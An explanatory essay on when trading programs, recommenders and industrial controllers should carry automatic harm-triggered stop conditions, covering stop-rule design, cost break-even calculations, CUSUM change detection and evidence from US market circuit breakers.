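# Which narrow deployed algorithms should carry harm-triggered stop conditions

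## What is a harm-triggered stop condition?

A stop condition is a rule that halts, limits or replaces a running algorithm when a measured signal of harm crosses a set level. On 13 January 2010, an automated trading program at the firm Blue Fire Capital malfunctioned and sent about 600 buy and sell orders for futures on the S&P 500 share index in about two seconds. It then sent about 1,600 more, each above the trading platform's limit of 2,000 contracts per order. The platform rejected these orders, and the rejections caused the program to shut itself down. CME Group, which operates the exchange, describes the incident in its ruling, *Notice of Disciplinary Action* (2012).

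The rule worked, but late, because the first 600 orders averaged fewer than 1,000 contracts each and passed the size limit. The program traded about 200,000 contracts, 94% of them with itself. The disciplinary panel found that the program had too few checks on orders before they went out, and that the firm's managers did not know whether the program included some of those checks. Blue Fire settled without admitting or denying the violations and paid a $150,000 fine.

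Blue Fire's program was a narrow deployed algorithm, meaning software that does one kind of task and whose outputs take effect without a person approving each one. The main examples are trading programs, recommenders and industrial controllers. A trading program works out when to buy and sell and sends the orders to an exchange. A recommender chooses and ranks what each user of a platform sees. An industrial controller reads sensors and adjusts equipment such as valves, pumps and chillers. In machine-learning controllers, a model trained on data picks the settings. Yokogawa (2025), a Japanese maker of control systems, reports that several such controllers now directly run the unit that strips acid gas at the Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia.

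### The five parts

A stop condition has five parts. The trigger signal is the monitored quantity, and the threshold is the level of that signal at which the stop condition takes effect. The action is what then happens to the algorithm. The fallback is the simpler system or human operator that takes over. The restart rule sets the conditions under which the algorithm may run again, including who must approve it.

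The table shows these parts in three real designs. The trading example, from NYSE's *Rules of the New York Stock Exchange LLC*, is an optional credit limit that either a trading firm or its clearing firm (the firm that settles its trades) can set. The recommender example comes from *AgentX* (2026), which describes a system that writes and tests changes to the recommender of the Chinese video app Kuaishou. For the industrial example, *From Data to Valves* (Ali, Rehman and colleagues, 2026) describes a learned controller for hotel cooling valves. It has so far run only in "shadow" mode, in which the software logs the controller's advice without carrying it out.

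| Part | Trading program: credit limit | Recommender: trial of a new ranking | Industrial controller: hotel cooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger signal | The day's purchases plus sales, in dollars, counting unfilled orders | A combined score of several business measures | Measured rate of violations |
| Threshold | An amount that the firm or its clearing firm chooses | A separate level for each business area | 0.60 |
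| Action | Notify; or block new orders; or block them and cancel waiting ones | Block the change if the damage is severe; send it to human review if moderate | Demote the controller to shadow mode |
| Fallback | The firm's staff, who can still cancel orders | The ranking already in use | The building's existing control system |
| Restart rule | Consent of the firm, and of its clearing firm where the firm has agreed to that | Exception review, if the gain is large enough to justify the damage | At least five hours and a predicted violation rate below 0.40, or an operator's decision |

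The hotel controller has two thresholds, a violation rate of 0.60 to stop and 0.40 to restart. With a single threshold, a controller whose rate stayed close to it would keep switching in and out of service. The stop rule uses measured violations, but the restart rule has to use a prediction, because a controller in shadow mode moves no valves and so causes no violations to measure.

With the simplest threshold, a system acts as soon as the signal *s* reaches the level *θ*. Real signals are noisy, so designers usually require more than one bad reading. Meta tests changes to its recommender services by replaying recorded user requests through them, and some of the resulting calls reach machines that also serve real users. *FIRE* (Nadgowda, Mitra and colleagues, 2026) describes the monitor that protects those machines. After a warm-up period, it counts consecutive bad readings and cancels the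 test when the count reaches a set number.

The travel platform Airbnb uses a statistical threshold instead. *How Airbnb safeguards changes in production*, by Lin, Ramasamy and colleagues, says the system shuts down a trial of a new version if a metric falls by more than 20% with an adjusted p-value of 0.01 or less, which means roughly that chance alone would rarely produce such a drop. The p-value condition matters because a system that checks many metrics many times will record some large drops by chance.

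### Kinds of stop

A full halt ends everything the algorithm is doing, as when Blue Fire's program shut down, while a partial halt leaves something running. For example, if a firm chooses "block only" under the NYSE rule, the exchange refuses its new orders, but orders already waiting in the market can still trade.

Throttling slows the algorithm without stopping it. A trading throttle caps how many orders a program can send in a given time; Blue Fire's program lacked an adequate one. The nearest equivalent on a social platform is demotion, which shows a post to fewer people without removing it. The effect of a throttle can be hard to foresee. An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University simulates one post spreading through a network. Cutting each user's chance of seeing the post by 10% barely changed its reach, while cutting it by 20% reduced the reach by a factor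 of ten.

Other actions replace the algorithm with something else. For a recommender or a website, the replacement is often the earlier version, which most users are still on because engineers usually release a change to a small share of users first. Industrial controllers tend to hand over to older rules. Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022), in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, tested a learned controller on the cooling plants of two live sites, a university and a mixed commercial building. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that when no action open to that controller is safe, the controller hands the plant back to its ordinary rule-based program. Handover to a person is slower and suits cases where somebody has to weigh a gain against a harm, which is why Kuaishou's system sends cases of moderate damage to human review.

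Stops also differ in whether a person or a system triggers them. Under the NYSE rule, the credit limit acts automatically, while a separate kill switch lets the firm tell the exchange to cancel its orders or block new ones. Stops are automated mainly for speed. Microsoft's *Patterns of Trustworthy Experimentation* recommends shutting down harmful tests automatically because the team in charge may take a while to react, and gives the example of a Bing test in which a bug sent users to a "404" error page. Automatic stops are not always fast, though. For Meta's most active monitors, the median time from the first bad reading to cancellation was 62 seconds, while Blue Fire's burst of accepted orders took two seconds.

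Manual stops cover harms that nobody thought to write down. Luo and colleagues found that a building manager could easily say whether a given situation broke a constraint, but that listing all the constraints in advance was very difficult. They ended up with 59 constraints on the controller's actions and 24 on sensor readings, and had to keep revising them during the trial. This is a good reason to let a person stop the system even where the automatic rules look thorough. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) reports that operators in Google's data centres can take the cooling out of AI control at any time.

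These stops all act on the algorithm, but others act on its surroundings. A market circuit breaker halts trading for everybody when prices fall by a preset amount, whatever caused the fall. In a factory, an interlock (a protective device separate from the main controller) can close a valve regardless of what the controller commands. On a video app, a screen-time break interrupts the user's session without changing how the app ranks videos. Stops of this type don't require anyone to identify which algorithm is at fault, but they also stop algorithms that were doing no harm.

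Blocks also differ in firmness. A hard block, such as the 2,000-contract limit, rejects an order outright, while a soft block gives a warning that the trader can override. Screen-time reminders are often soft too. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026) criticizes TikTok's reminders for being easy to dismiss.

### False stops, missed stops and the safe state

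A false stop occurs when the rule stops the algorithm even though no harm was under way or coming. Engineers call this a spurious trip. A missed stop occurs when the rule acts only after harm has occurred, or never acts on it at all.

Trading systems have often kept running when they should have been stopped. On 3 June 2013, a faulty server at Citadel Securities spent about a minute resending orders that the exchange had already filled, which moved the price of S&P 500 futures, according to CME Group's *Notice of Disciplinary Action* (2015). Ten months earlier, the trading firm Knight Capital had lost over $460 million in 45 minutes, according to Markets Media's *Exchanges Bank on ‘Kill Switches’ to Prevent Future Trading Knightmares*. NYSE now lists among its risk controls a limit on duplicate orders, aimed at faults like Citadel's.

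False stops leave less of a public record because they usually result only in lost time or output. Airbnb engineers worried that false alarms would force teams to restart their trials. Luo and colleagues found that they had set some of their constraints too tightly. The building's conventional controller broke them as well, and at times the constraints conflicted and left the learned controller with no permitted action.

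Meta reported a case that fits neither definition well. Over three months, its monitors cancelled about 5% of the tests on one ranking service. About 81% of those cancellations came from a detector that counts crashes in a shared service. The detector does not identify which test caused the crashes, so one disturbance can cancel several tests at once. The harm was real, so these were not false stops in the strict sense, but cancelling a test unrelated to the crashes did nothing to end them.

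Raising the threshold, or requiring more bad readings in a row, reduces false stops but lets real harm continue longer before the rule acts. Some harm happens too quickly for any setting to help. For example, a single malformed request can disable one of Meta's machines, and Nadgowda and colleagues say the remedy is to check requests before the machine accepts them.

How much harm a stop prevents also depends on whether the system has a safe state, meaning a condition in which it does little or no harm. A trading program with no orders in the market can make no more trades, but the firm still owns whatever the program bought, and the price can keep falling. For a recommender, the earlier ranking is a safe state only if the harm began when the ranking changed. If the harm comes from a ranking method used for years, there may be no harmless version to restore.

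In a plant, the physical process continues after the algorithm stops. Google's cooling system switches gradually to a neutral state if the AI breaks a safety constraint, to prevent sudden changes. The buildings in Luo and colleagues' trial had a rule against turning chillers on and off more than once every two hours, so even a justified stop could not switch all the equipment at once. At Fadhili, Yokogawa connected its learned controllers to the plant's existing control system to use the safety functions already there.

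### Harm and its proxy

The trigger signal is usually a proxy, something measurable that tends to change with the harm. The proxy's quality varies greatly among the three kinds of algorithm.

Harm is easiest to measure in trading. A position's gain or loss is the number of contracts or shares held, multiplied by the change in price since purchase (futures add a fixed multiplier). The firm knows both quantities almost immediately, the result is in money, and the account number shows whose loss it is. According to Markets Media, after the Knight failure the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago listed controls that could have reduced the damage: a kill switch and limits on orders per period, positions held during the day, and profit and loss.

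A loss is nearly the same thing as harm to the firm, but it can be a poor measure of harm to everyone else in the market. Blue Fire's program traded mostly with its own account, and in such a trade the gain on one side cancels the loss on the other. A loss limit would have counted little from those trades except fees, while other traders saw what looked like a surge of competitive buying and selling. The NYSE credit limit is also in dollars and uses the same records, but it adds purchases to sales. A limit built that way would have detected the fault, because its running total would have risen with every one of those trades.

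Harm from industrial controllers is almost as easy to measure. The physics linking temperature to an overheated room or server is well understood, and thermometers are cheap. But sensors drift. When one chiller runs alone, the thermometer at its outlet should agree with the one on the pipe it feeds. Luo and colleagues found that the two often disagreed, and that one reading jumped when somebody recalibrated the sensor. As a sensor drifts, the actual temperature that triggers a stop changes, even if the threshold setting stays the same.

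Critics of recommenders worry most about harm that happens to a person over weeks or months, mostly away from the screen. The platform records clicks, likes and viewing time. The Knight Institute essay explains that companies have no good way to connect one ranking decision to its long-term result, so they rank posts by predicted engagement, a score built from what users do moment to moment. Engagement goes up both when a user is enjoying the app and when the user cannot put it down. Changing the measure does not remove the problem. YouTube ranked videos by clicks until 2012, which led to misleading thumbnails, and then switched to expected watch time.

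Regulators are now challenging watch time as well. On 6 November 2026 the European Commission issued preliminary findings that TikTok's main feed breaks the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. The Commission argues that the more a user interacts with one type of content, the more of it the feed recommends, which can be harmful when the content concerns, for example, sadness or body image (quoted in Martin, 2026, *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’*). *EU says 'rabbit hole' video feeds on TikTok violate its digital rules* (Chan, 2026) reports that regulators want TikTok to stop relying on viewing time as a metric for recommendations. TikTok calls the findings "fundamentally inaccurate".

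In its earlier findings, from February 2026, the Commission identified how long minors spend on the app at night and how often users open it as signals that may be closer to the harm. A platform can measure these as easily as an exchange counts orders. It is much less clear where to set the threshold, because the same hour of videos at one in the morning might be a symptom of something serious or just a school holiday.

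The stop rules that Meta and Kuaishou describe for their recommenders avoid this difficulty because they are based mainly on crashes and business measures. *AgentX* reports a 0.561% rise in the time users spend in the app as one of its successes. Under a stop condition based on the Commission's view, the same rise might have counted as a warning.

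## When does an automatic stop do more good than harm?

An automatic stop is worth having if the losses it prevents add up to more than its false stops cost. Suppose that a stop averts a net loss *B* when harm is under way, and that a false stop costs *C* in lost trades, lost output and staff time. *B* is a net figure because even a correct stop has a cost, which comes off the loss averted. If the probability of harm, given the current signal, is *p*, then stopping has an expected gain of *pB* and an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*C*. The gain is larger when

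*p* > *C* / (*C* + *B*)

The right-hand side is the break-even probability. If a false stop causes as much harm as a true stop prevents, the break-even probability is 50%. If a true stop prevents 99 times as much harm as a false stop causes, it falls to 1%, so a signal that is wrong 98 times out of 100 still justifies stopping.

The formula applies a general principle of decision-making under uncertainty. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) states it for programs that sort cases into classes: choose the option with the lowest expected cost, given the probability of each class. An example from the machine-learning library scikit-learn applies this to bank loans. Mistaking a bad credit risk for a good one costs five times as much, on average, as the opposite mistake. The bank should therefore turn down any applicant with more than a one-in-six chance of being a bad risk,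 even if the applicant is probably a good one. The example also covers card fraud, where the cost of a mistake depends on the size of the transaction. Similarly, *B* grows with the position a trading program holds, so a firm could reasonably stop the program on weaker evidence when the position is large.

### Base rates

Engineers rarely know *p* directly. They are more likely to know how often the alarm goes off during harm and how often it goes off in normal running. The likelihood ratio *L* is the rate during harm divided by the rate in normal running. By Bayes' rule, the odds of harm after an alarm are *L* times the odds before it. If *π* is the base rate, meaning the share of hours in which harm occurs, the rule becomes: stop when

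*L* > (*C* / *B*) × (1 − *π*) / *π*

Suppose an algorithm causes harm in one hour in every 1,000. Its detector raises an alarm in 95% of the harmful hours and 1% of the harmless ones, so *L* is 95. Stopping the algorithm during a harmful hour saves $5 million.

In 100,000 hours, or about eleven years of continuous running, 100 hours would be harmful and 99,900 harmless. The detector would stop the algorithm in 95 of the harmful hours and 999 of the harmless ones, so only about 9% of stops would be justified. The rule could still save the firm money, because the true stops save an average of $4,750 per hour of running. False stops would cost about $500 per hour of running if each one cost $50,000, and $9,990 if each one cost $1 million. The rule breaks even when a false stop costs about $475,000, and above that the firm would do better without it.

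The table adds two variations. In one, harm is ten times rarer. In the other, the firm raises the threshold so that the detector catches only 60% of harmful hours but gives false alarms in just 0.1% of harmless ones.

| Case | Share of stops justified | Break-even probability | Saved per hour | Cost of false stops per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False stop costs $50,000 | 8.7% | 0.99% | $4,750 | $500 |
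| False stop costs $1 million | 8.7% | 16.7% | $4,750 | $9,990 |
| False stop costs $50,000; harm ten times rarer | 0.94% | 0.99% | $475 | $500 |
| False stop costs $1 million; higher threshold | 37.5% | 16.7% | $3,000 | $999 |

When harm is ten times rarer, the rule costs more than it saves, even if false stops are cheap and the detector is just as accurate. With the higher threshold, the rule misses 40% of the harm but still saves more than it costs when each false stop costs $1 million. For rare harms, reducing false alarms usually helps more than catching the last few cases. Here, raising detection from 95% to 100% would add only $250 per hour in benefit.

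The base rate is often the hardest of these numbers to find. To be 95% confident that harm occurs in fewer than one hour in 10,000, a firm would need about 30,000 hours without an incident, which is more than three years of continuous running. A firm that updates its software every week may never build such a record for any one version. Costs can be uncertain too. *How to deal with the case when one class is rare* (Elkan, 2001) describes work with Zadrozny on cases where both the costs and the probabilities must be estimated. Rough estimates are good enough when the answer is far from break-even. With false stops at $50,000, the rule in the example would still pay if the firm had overestimated *B* ninefold.

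### How speed changes the saving

The saving from a true stop depends heavily on time. Suppose harm costs *r* dollars per minute, a person would end it after *H* minutes, and the automatic rule would end it after *A* minutes. Then, before subtracting the cost of stopping,

*B* = *r* × (*H* − *A*)

Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in 45 minutes, or about $10 million per minute. If the firm lost money at an even pace, an automatic stop after one minute would have saved about $450 million. A false stop would rarely cost a trading firm close to that much.

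This formula assumes the harm is still happening when the automatic rule acts. Blue Fire's burst of accepted orders would have ended before a monitor like Meta's reacted, so the saving would have been zero. Statisticians usually judge a detector by its average delay. *Detecting an Intermittent Change of Unknown Duration* (2022) argues that this measure may not suit short-lived changes, where an alarm after the change has ended can be as bad as a miss. Automatic stops save most when the harm happens too fast for people to stop but lasts longer than the detector needs to react.

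An automatic stop has little advantage over a person when harm builds slowly. Suppose a recommender does $5 million of harm evenly over six months, about $28,000 a day, and a review team could act within a day of an alarm. Stopping immediately would then prevent at most $28,000 of harm. If a false stop costs $50,000, the break-even probability is 64%, far above the 9% in the example.

Slow harm often continues because nobody looks for it, so the signal may still be worth watching. An alarm that opens a review costs much less than one that halts the system. At $500 per review, the false alarms in the example would cost about $5 per hour. For slow harms, it therefore usually makes sense to use the signal to alert a person, who decides whether to stop the system.

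### Adding up evidence over time

The example treats each hour as a separate decision, but most monitors take a stream of readings. One reading may be weak evidence even when twenty together are strong. The Shewhart chart, a standard tool of industrial quality control, compares each new reading with a limit. Xie, Zou and colleagues point out in *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (2021) that ignoring the earlier readings wastes information. In 1954 the statistician E. S. Page proposed the cumulative sum (CUSUM), a method that uses them.

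Each reading *x* gets a score, the log-likelihood ratio ℓ(*x*). This is the natural logarithm of how probable the reading is under harm divided by how probable it is in normal running. Readings more typical of harm score above zero, and readings more typical of normal running score below it. The monitor adds the scores to a running total *W*, resets the total to zero whenever it would go negative, and stops the algorithm when the total reaches a height *h*:

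*W* (new) = max(0, *W* (old) + ℓ(*x*)); stop when *W* ≥ *h*

For example, suppose normal readings follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and harm raises the average to 1. The score is then *x* − ½. Readings of 0.3, −0.2, 1.4, 0.9 and 1.6 score −0.2, −0.7, 0.9, 0.4 and 1.1, so the running total is 0, 0, 0.9, 1.3, 2.4.

The floor at zero keeps a long run of normal readings from hiding a new fault. Without it, 1,000 normal readings would bring the total to about −500, and harm would have to continue for another 1,000 readings to bring it back to zero. CUSUM also uses more of the data than Meta's count of consecutive bad readings, because one good reading resets that count to zero but lowers a CUSUM only by that reading's score.

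*Quickest Change Detection* (2012) shows that the method runs for an average of at least *e^h* readings before a false alarm. It detects harm after an average of roughly *h* / *I* readings, where *I*, the information per observation, is the average score of a reading once harm has begun. In the example, *I* is ½. With *h* = 9.2, false alarms are at least 9,900 readings apart on average, and the delay in detecting harm is about 18 readings. At one reading per minute, the algorithm would be stopped falsely no more than about once a week on average, and harm would be detected in about 18 minutes.

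The delay rises in proportion to the height *h*, while the time between false alarms rises exponentially with *h*. Making false alarms ten times rarer therefore requires raising *h* by only 2.3, which adds about five readings of delay.

A Shewhart chart with a similar false-alarm rate would need its limit at about 3.7 standard deviations and would take around 300 readings to detect the same shift, compared with 18 for CUSUM. For a shift of four standard deviations, the Shewhart chart would typically react in about two readings, slightly sooner than this CUSUM. Xie and colleagues cite a proof that, for a given false-alarm rate, the Shewhart chart has the best chance of catching a change at the moment it happens. This supports using Shewhart charts for sudden, large faults and CUSUM for gradual ones, and a trading program could easily have both kinds of fault.

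Small shifts are much harder to detect because information per observation falls with the square of the shift. A shift of a tenth of a standard deviation takes about 1,800 readings to detect at *h* = 9.2. Xie and colleagues demonstrate the trade-off between speed and false alarms on one simulated series with a shift of that size after 500 readings. CUSUM detected the shift 60 readings later with *h* = 2. It would have reacted faster with *h* = 1, but it gave a false alarm at reading 112. They note that 60 readings take two months at one per day and one second at 60 per second. A firm that can sample more often may get a faster stop without more false stops, provided the extra readings carry new information.

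#### How good CUSUM is, and when it fails

Page developed CUSUM by intuition, and the theory came later. Lorden (1971), in *Procedures for Reacting to a Change in Distribution*, looked for nearly optimal rules. Tartakovsky, Bartroff and colleagues (2025), in *Change, dependence, and discovery*, explain that Lorden compared all rules with an average time to false alarm of at least *γ* readings, and judged each by its worst average delay, whatever the moment of change and the readings before it. For large *γ*, no rule can do much better than log *γ* / *I*, and CUSUM with *h* = log *γ* achieves this. In 1986 Moustakides proved that CUSUM is exactly optimal by this standard, not only for large *γ*.

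These results assume that the designer knows what readings look like during normal operation and during harm. If normal behavior drifts, the false-alarm guarantee no longer holds. In the example, a harmless rise of half a standard deviation would cut the average time to a false alarm from at least 9,900 readings to roughly 100. Markets and user behavior drift constantly, so a CUSUM on a trading program or recommender needs regular recalibration.

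The simple version also assumes that readings are independent. If a logging fault recorded every reading twice, the total would climb twice as fast, and the guaranteed average would again fall to about 100 distinct readings. Tartakovsky and colleagues describe how T. L. Lai extended the method to dependent data by scoring each reading given the ones before it. This works, but the designer needs a model of the dependence.

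The size of the harmful shift is often unknown as well. The designer can estimate it from the data as they arrive, which takes more computing, but still has to decide which shifts are worth catching. *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a review of Lorden's work, explains that statisticians choosing between two hypotheses commonly leave an "indifference zone" between them, because when the true state is close to both, the right choice matters little and may be impossible to determine.

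#### Choosing the height

If the designer knows how often harm begins, the monitor can directly track the probability that harm has begun. Karunamuni and Zhang (1996), in *Empirical Bayes Detection of a Change in Distribution*, credit the mathematician Albert Shiryaev with the basic result. If harm is equally likely to begin at each reading, the best rule is to stop as soon as this probability passes a fixed level. This resembles the break-even rule, but the level is not *C* / (*C* + *B*), because a monitor that waits for one more reading can still stop later.

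*Quickest Change Detection* reports simulations of Shiryaev's rule for a shift of one standard deviation and a 1% chance of change at each reading. When 12% of stops were false, the average delay was 6.9 readings. Cutting the false share to about 0.06% raised the delay to 18.6 readings.

A designer can also fix the longest acceptable delay first and then minimize false alarms, as Mei (2006) does in *Sequential Change-Point Detection When Unknown Parameters Are Present in the Pre-Change Distribution*. This order suits fast harms, where a firm may know how many minutes of losses it can survive. If the firm in the example could tolerate only ten readings of delay, *h* would be 5, and the guaranteed average time to a false alarm would be about 150 readings. If the firm can't accept false alarms that often, it needs a better signal, because no choice of *h* will meet both requirements.

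The costs can also determine *h*. Suppose the $5 million in the earlier example comes from losing $100,000 per minute for the 50 minutes a person would take to react. A CUSUM with *h* = 9.2 and one reading per minute acts after about 18 minutes, so it saves about $3.2 million each time harm occurs. If that happens once every 1,000 hours, the saving is about $3,200 per hour of running. If a false stop costs $1 million, false stops could cost up to about $6,100 per hour, so the rule may well lose money.

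Raising *h* to 12.6 increases the delay to 25 minutes and cuts the saving to about $2,500 per hour, but false stops now cost no more than about $200 per hour. The extra seven minutes of delay make the stop worthwhile even if each false stop costs $1 million. This works only because the person is slow to react. If somebody would react within 20 minutes, the stop would usually trigger too late to help.

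### Which algorithms are good candidates

Seven features of an algorithm and its surroundings determine the quantities in these formulas. These features can serve as criteria for deciding whether the algorithm should have a stop condition.

| Criterion | Role in the calculation | A stop is more useful when |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of harm | Minutes gained over a person | Harm is too fast for people but not for the detector |
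| Size and reversibility of harm | Loss per minute, and how much of it is permanent | Losses are large and hard to undo |
| Measurable signal | Likelihood ratio, or information per observation | Harmful readings differ clearly from normal ones |
| Safe state | Cost of a correct stop, which reduces *B* | Little harm continues after the stop |
| Many copies acting alike | Multiplies *B*, and sometimes *C* | Copies share faults, and the fallback can replace them all |
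| Cost of false stops | *C* | The fallback does the job almost as well |
| Resistance to deliberate triggering | Rate of false stops | Outsiders cannot easily fake the signal |

Reversibility affects both *B* and *C*. If an exchange can cancel bad trades the same afternoon, *B* is only the cost of the cleanup. If a false stop is easy to undo, *C* is small too. Because the formula uses averages, it can still understate the largest losses. One loss of $50 million counts the same as ten losses of $5 million, even though a firm might survive the smaller losses and go bankrupt from the large one.

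If a system has no safe state to stop in, an automatic stop may never be justified. When stopping does as much damage as it prevents, *B* is zero and the break-even probability is 100%. A better detector would not help, because it would not reduce the damage that follows a stop.

With many copies, a shared fault does more damage but is also easier to detect. Suppose ten copies of a controller develop the same fault, which shifts each one's readings by a standard deviation. If the random variation in their readings is independent, a monitor that adds up all the scores gets ten times the information per round and detects the fault in about two rounds instead of 18. Monitoring each copy separately loses this advantage and causes more false stops. If each of 100 copies has a 1% chance of a false stop per hour, there will be an average of one false stop per hour. If all the copies stop together,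 *C* may rise faster than the number of copies, because control room staff who can run one plant by hand may be unable to run ten.

Deliberate triggering needs separate attention because the theory covers only adversaries who choose when real harm begins. *Quickest Change Detection* reports that Moustakides interpreted Lorden's worst case as the delay that results when an adversary sees every reading and chooses the worst moment for the change to begin. CUSUM is therefore as good a defense as any against someone who times real harm this way.

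The rule gives no protection against someone who fakes the readings. Someone who can raise them by one standard deviation could trigger the stop after about 18 readings, just as real harm would. In the hourly example, where each false stop costs $50,000, the rule would cost more than it saves if outsiders triggered it more than about once every 12 hours. Requiring several independent sensors to agree, as industrial plants often do, makes the readings harder to fake.

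### What the formula omits

The formula treats the base rate as fixed, but people may change their behavior once they know about the rule. Traders who expect a halt may rush to sell before it, and engineers may release riskier changes because they trust the stop to catch mistakes. In the hourly example, operators would see more than ten false stops for every justified one, and they might start overriding the rule or restarting the algorithm without checking. The calculated saving would then be too high, even if every number in it was right when the rule was introduced.

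It also ignores who bears the gains and losses, and the firm that sets the threshold often bears only some of them. Suppose that $200,000 of the $5 million of harm in the example falls on the firm and the rest on its customers. If a false stop costs the firm $50,000, its break-even probability is 20%, compared with about 1% for everyone together. When 9% of stops are justified, the firm would save about $300 per hour by leaving the rule out, while its customers would lose about $4,600 per hour.

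A platform can also have good reason to set its threshold too low. If it faces fines for leaving harmful posts up, it may lose almost nothing when it removes a harmless one, because the loss falls mostly on the person who wrote it.

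## Do trading halts calm markets?

Prices usually move less after a trading halt than just before it. But they also tend to settle after extreme swings without a halt, so the halt may not be the cause. The studies that best account for this find small or mixed benefits. Several studies also find that halted stocks cost more to trade for a while afterwards.

Stock markets offer the best evidence on stop conditions because their halts are automatic and public. In the US, anyone can look up the rule, the second it triggered a halt, and the prices before and after. A researcher studying Meta's or Kuaishou's stop rules would have to rely on what those companies publish.

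### The US market-wide rule

On 19 October 1987 the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of large US companies, fell 22.6%. A commission under Nicholas Brady partly blamed portfolio insurance, a strategy that made investors sell more index futures as prices fell. Kodres notes in *Are Circuit Breakers Doing Their Job?* that later studies questioned this diagnosis. The commission's proposal to halt trading in shares and futures together outlasted that diagnosis. Halts were meant to give traders time to think and keep prices from overshooting, but nobody expected them to change the direction of prices.

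Exchanges have had trouble finding the right threshold. This history comes from the *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), which US exchanges wrote with advisers from six trading and investment firms. The first thresholds, in 1988, were falls of 250 and 400 points, then equal to 12% and 19% of the Dow. As share prices rose, a fixed number of points became a much smaller percentage fall. On 27 October 1997, even after the exchanges had raised the thresholds, the first halt came at a fall of only 4.54%, and a second closed the market for the day. Staff at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US market regulator, later pointed out that the Dow had fallen that far on 11 earlier days since 1945. They saw little sign that the market had been running out of buyers, so it was a false stop in the terms used here.

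The exchanges then switched to percentages, starting at 10%. In the "Flash Crash" of 6 May 2010 the Dow fell about 9% and rebounded within minutes, without a market-wide halt. The industry decided that 10% was too high, and in 2012 the exchanges adopted the present rule:

1. Before the market opens, a computer system works out the levels 7%, 13% and 20% below the previous day's close of the S&P 500. After a close of 5,000, these are 4,650, 4,350 and 4,000.
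2. From 9:30 a.m. the system checks the index every second.
3. If the index falls to the 7% or 13% level before 3:25 p.m., exchanges halt all US stocks and stock options for 15 minutes. Each level can cause only one halt a day.
4. If the index falls 20% at any time, trading ends for the day.
5. After a 15-minute halt, each stock's listing exchange holds an auction, which matches the waiting orders at a single price. Continuous trading then resumes.

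The trigger signal can lag behind the market. The index uses each stock's latest official sale price, or the previous close if the stock has not yet traded that day. Connault (2020), in *Price Discovery During Market Wide Circuit Breakers (Part 1)*, examined the halt of 9 March 2020. An index built from current prices would have crossed the 7% level at 9:30:01. The official index crossed it more than four minutes later, because many stocks on the New York exchange had not opened.

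Part of the halt is still manual. CME learned of the March 2020 halts on a conference call, and its staff stopped futures trading by hand about a minute after each one began. Traders exchanged about 4,400 contracts in those gaps.

### Price bands for single stocks

A market-wide halt doesn't trigger when one company's shares collapse while the index holds steady. In the Flash Crash, some shares traded for as little as one cent. US exchanges responded by pausing single stocks that moved 10% within five minutes. According to Moise's *Circuit Breakers, Illiquidity, and the COVID-19 Crisis*, this rule halted large stocks too often, and an erroneous trade could trigger it.

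Its replacement, Limit Up-Limit Down, took effect in stages from 2013. It sets a price band around a reference price, the average trade price over the past five minutes. For most large stocks above $3 the band is 5% either way, and for most smaller ones it is 10%. If a large stock's reference price is $100, nobody can trade it below $95 or above $105. When selling pushes the quotes to the edge of the band, the stock enters a "limit state". If the quotes recover within 15 seconds, trading continues. Otherwise trading pauses for five minutes and resumes with an auction.

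The 15-second wait serves the same purpose as Meta's count of consecutive bad readings. In the first four months of 2020, large stocks and funds reached the upper limit on 1,042 security-days (one security on one day) and the lower limit on 836. Moise's sample of pauses covers only 311, which suggests that many of the gaps closed without a pause.

The two US rules also respond to different kinds of price falls. The market-wide threshold stays fixed all day, while a stock's band follows its recent price. If a stock fell 20% at an even pace over an hour, its band would move down with it, and trading might never pause.

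### The missing comparison

To know whether a halt calmed the market, a researcher needs to know what prices would have done without it. Comparing prices in the minutes before and after the halt does not show this, because exchanges halt trading only at extreme moments.

Suppose a stock's volatility is 1 in calm ten-minute periods and 5 in turbulent ones, and that turbulence has a 70% chance of ending by the next period. If an exchange halts trading only in turbulent periods, average volatility will fall from 5 to 2.2 (0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 5) by the next period, even if the halts do nothing. Average volatility would also fall to 2.2 in equally turbulent stocks that kept trading, so comparing the two groups would show that the halts had no effect.

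Such a group is hard to find, since the rule halts every stock that crosses the limit. Some researchers instead use near-halts, stocks that came close to the limit and turned back. This creates a new bias, because the comparison group then includes only stocks whose prices stopped moving toward the limit. Brugler, Linton and colleagues (2018) showed this in *The cross-sectional spillovers of single stock circuit breakers* by applying an imaginary limit of 7% to London stocks. Crossing it appeared to raise volatility and trading volume sharply, though no halt had occurred. So before-and-after studies tend to make halts look better than they are, while simple comparisons with near-halts can make them look harmful.

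Even in hindsight, it is hard to tell whether a trading halt stopped the Flash Crash. At about 2:45 p.m., CME's system paused trading in S&P 500 futures for five seconds, around the time the Dow stopped falling. The pause may have broken the downward spiral, or buyers may have been about to return anyway.

### The four halts of March 2020

Fear over Covid-19 set off the 7% halt four times in eight trading days. The table uses the Working Group's figures, with each fall measured from the previous day's close.

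| Date | Halt began | Lowest point that day | Close |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34:13 a.m. | −8.01% | −7.6% |
| 12 March | 9:35:44 a.m. | −9.58% | −9.5% |
| 16 March | 9:30:01 a.m. | −12.18% | −12% |
| 18 March | 12:56:17 p.m. | −9.83% | −5.2% |

The index fell further after every halt but never reached the 13% level. The MWCB Working Group concluded that the halts appeared to have calmed the market without causing harm. It measured how much quotes moved from second to second, and compared the four halt days with January 2020 and with the other turbulent days between 24 February and 1 May. Those comparisons show what normal and turbulent trading look like, but not how 9 March would have gone without a halt. Three of the halts also began within six minutes of the opening, when trading is usually most volatile, so volatility would probably have fallen during the morning anyway. The data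 for 16 March include only one second of trading before the halt.

The group is also inconsistent about how calm the market became. In its detailed analysis, volatility settled at the level of the turbulent weeks, except in exchange-traded products, where it came close to January's level. Its conclusions say that volatility settled at January's level across the whole market. The detailed analysis is a much weaker result, since it means the halts returned most shares only to the ordinary turbulence of that spring.

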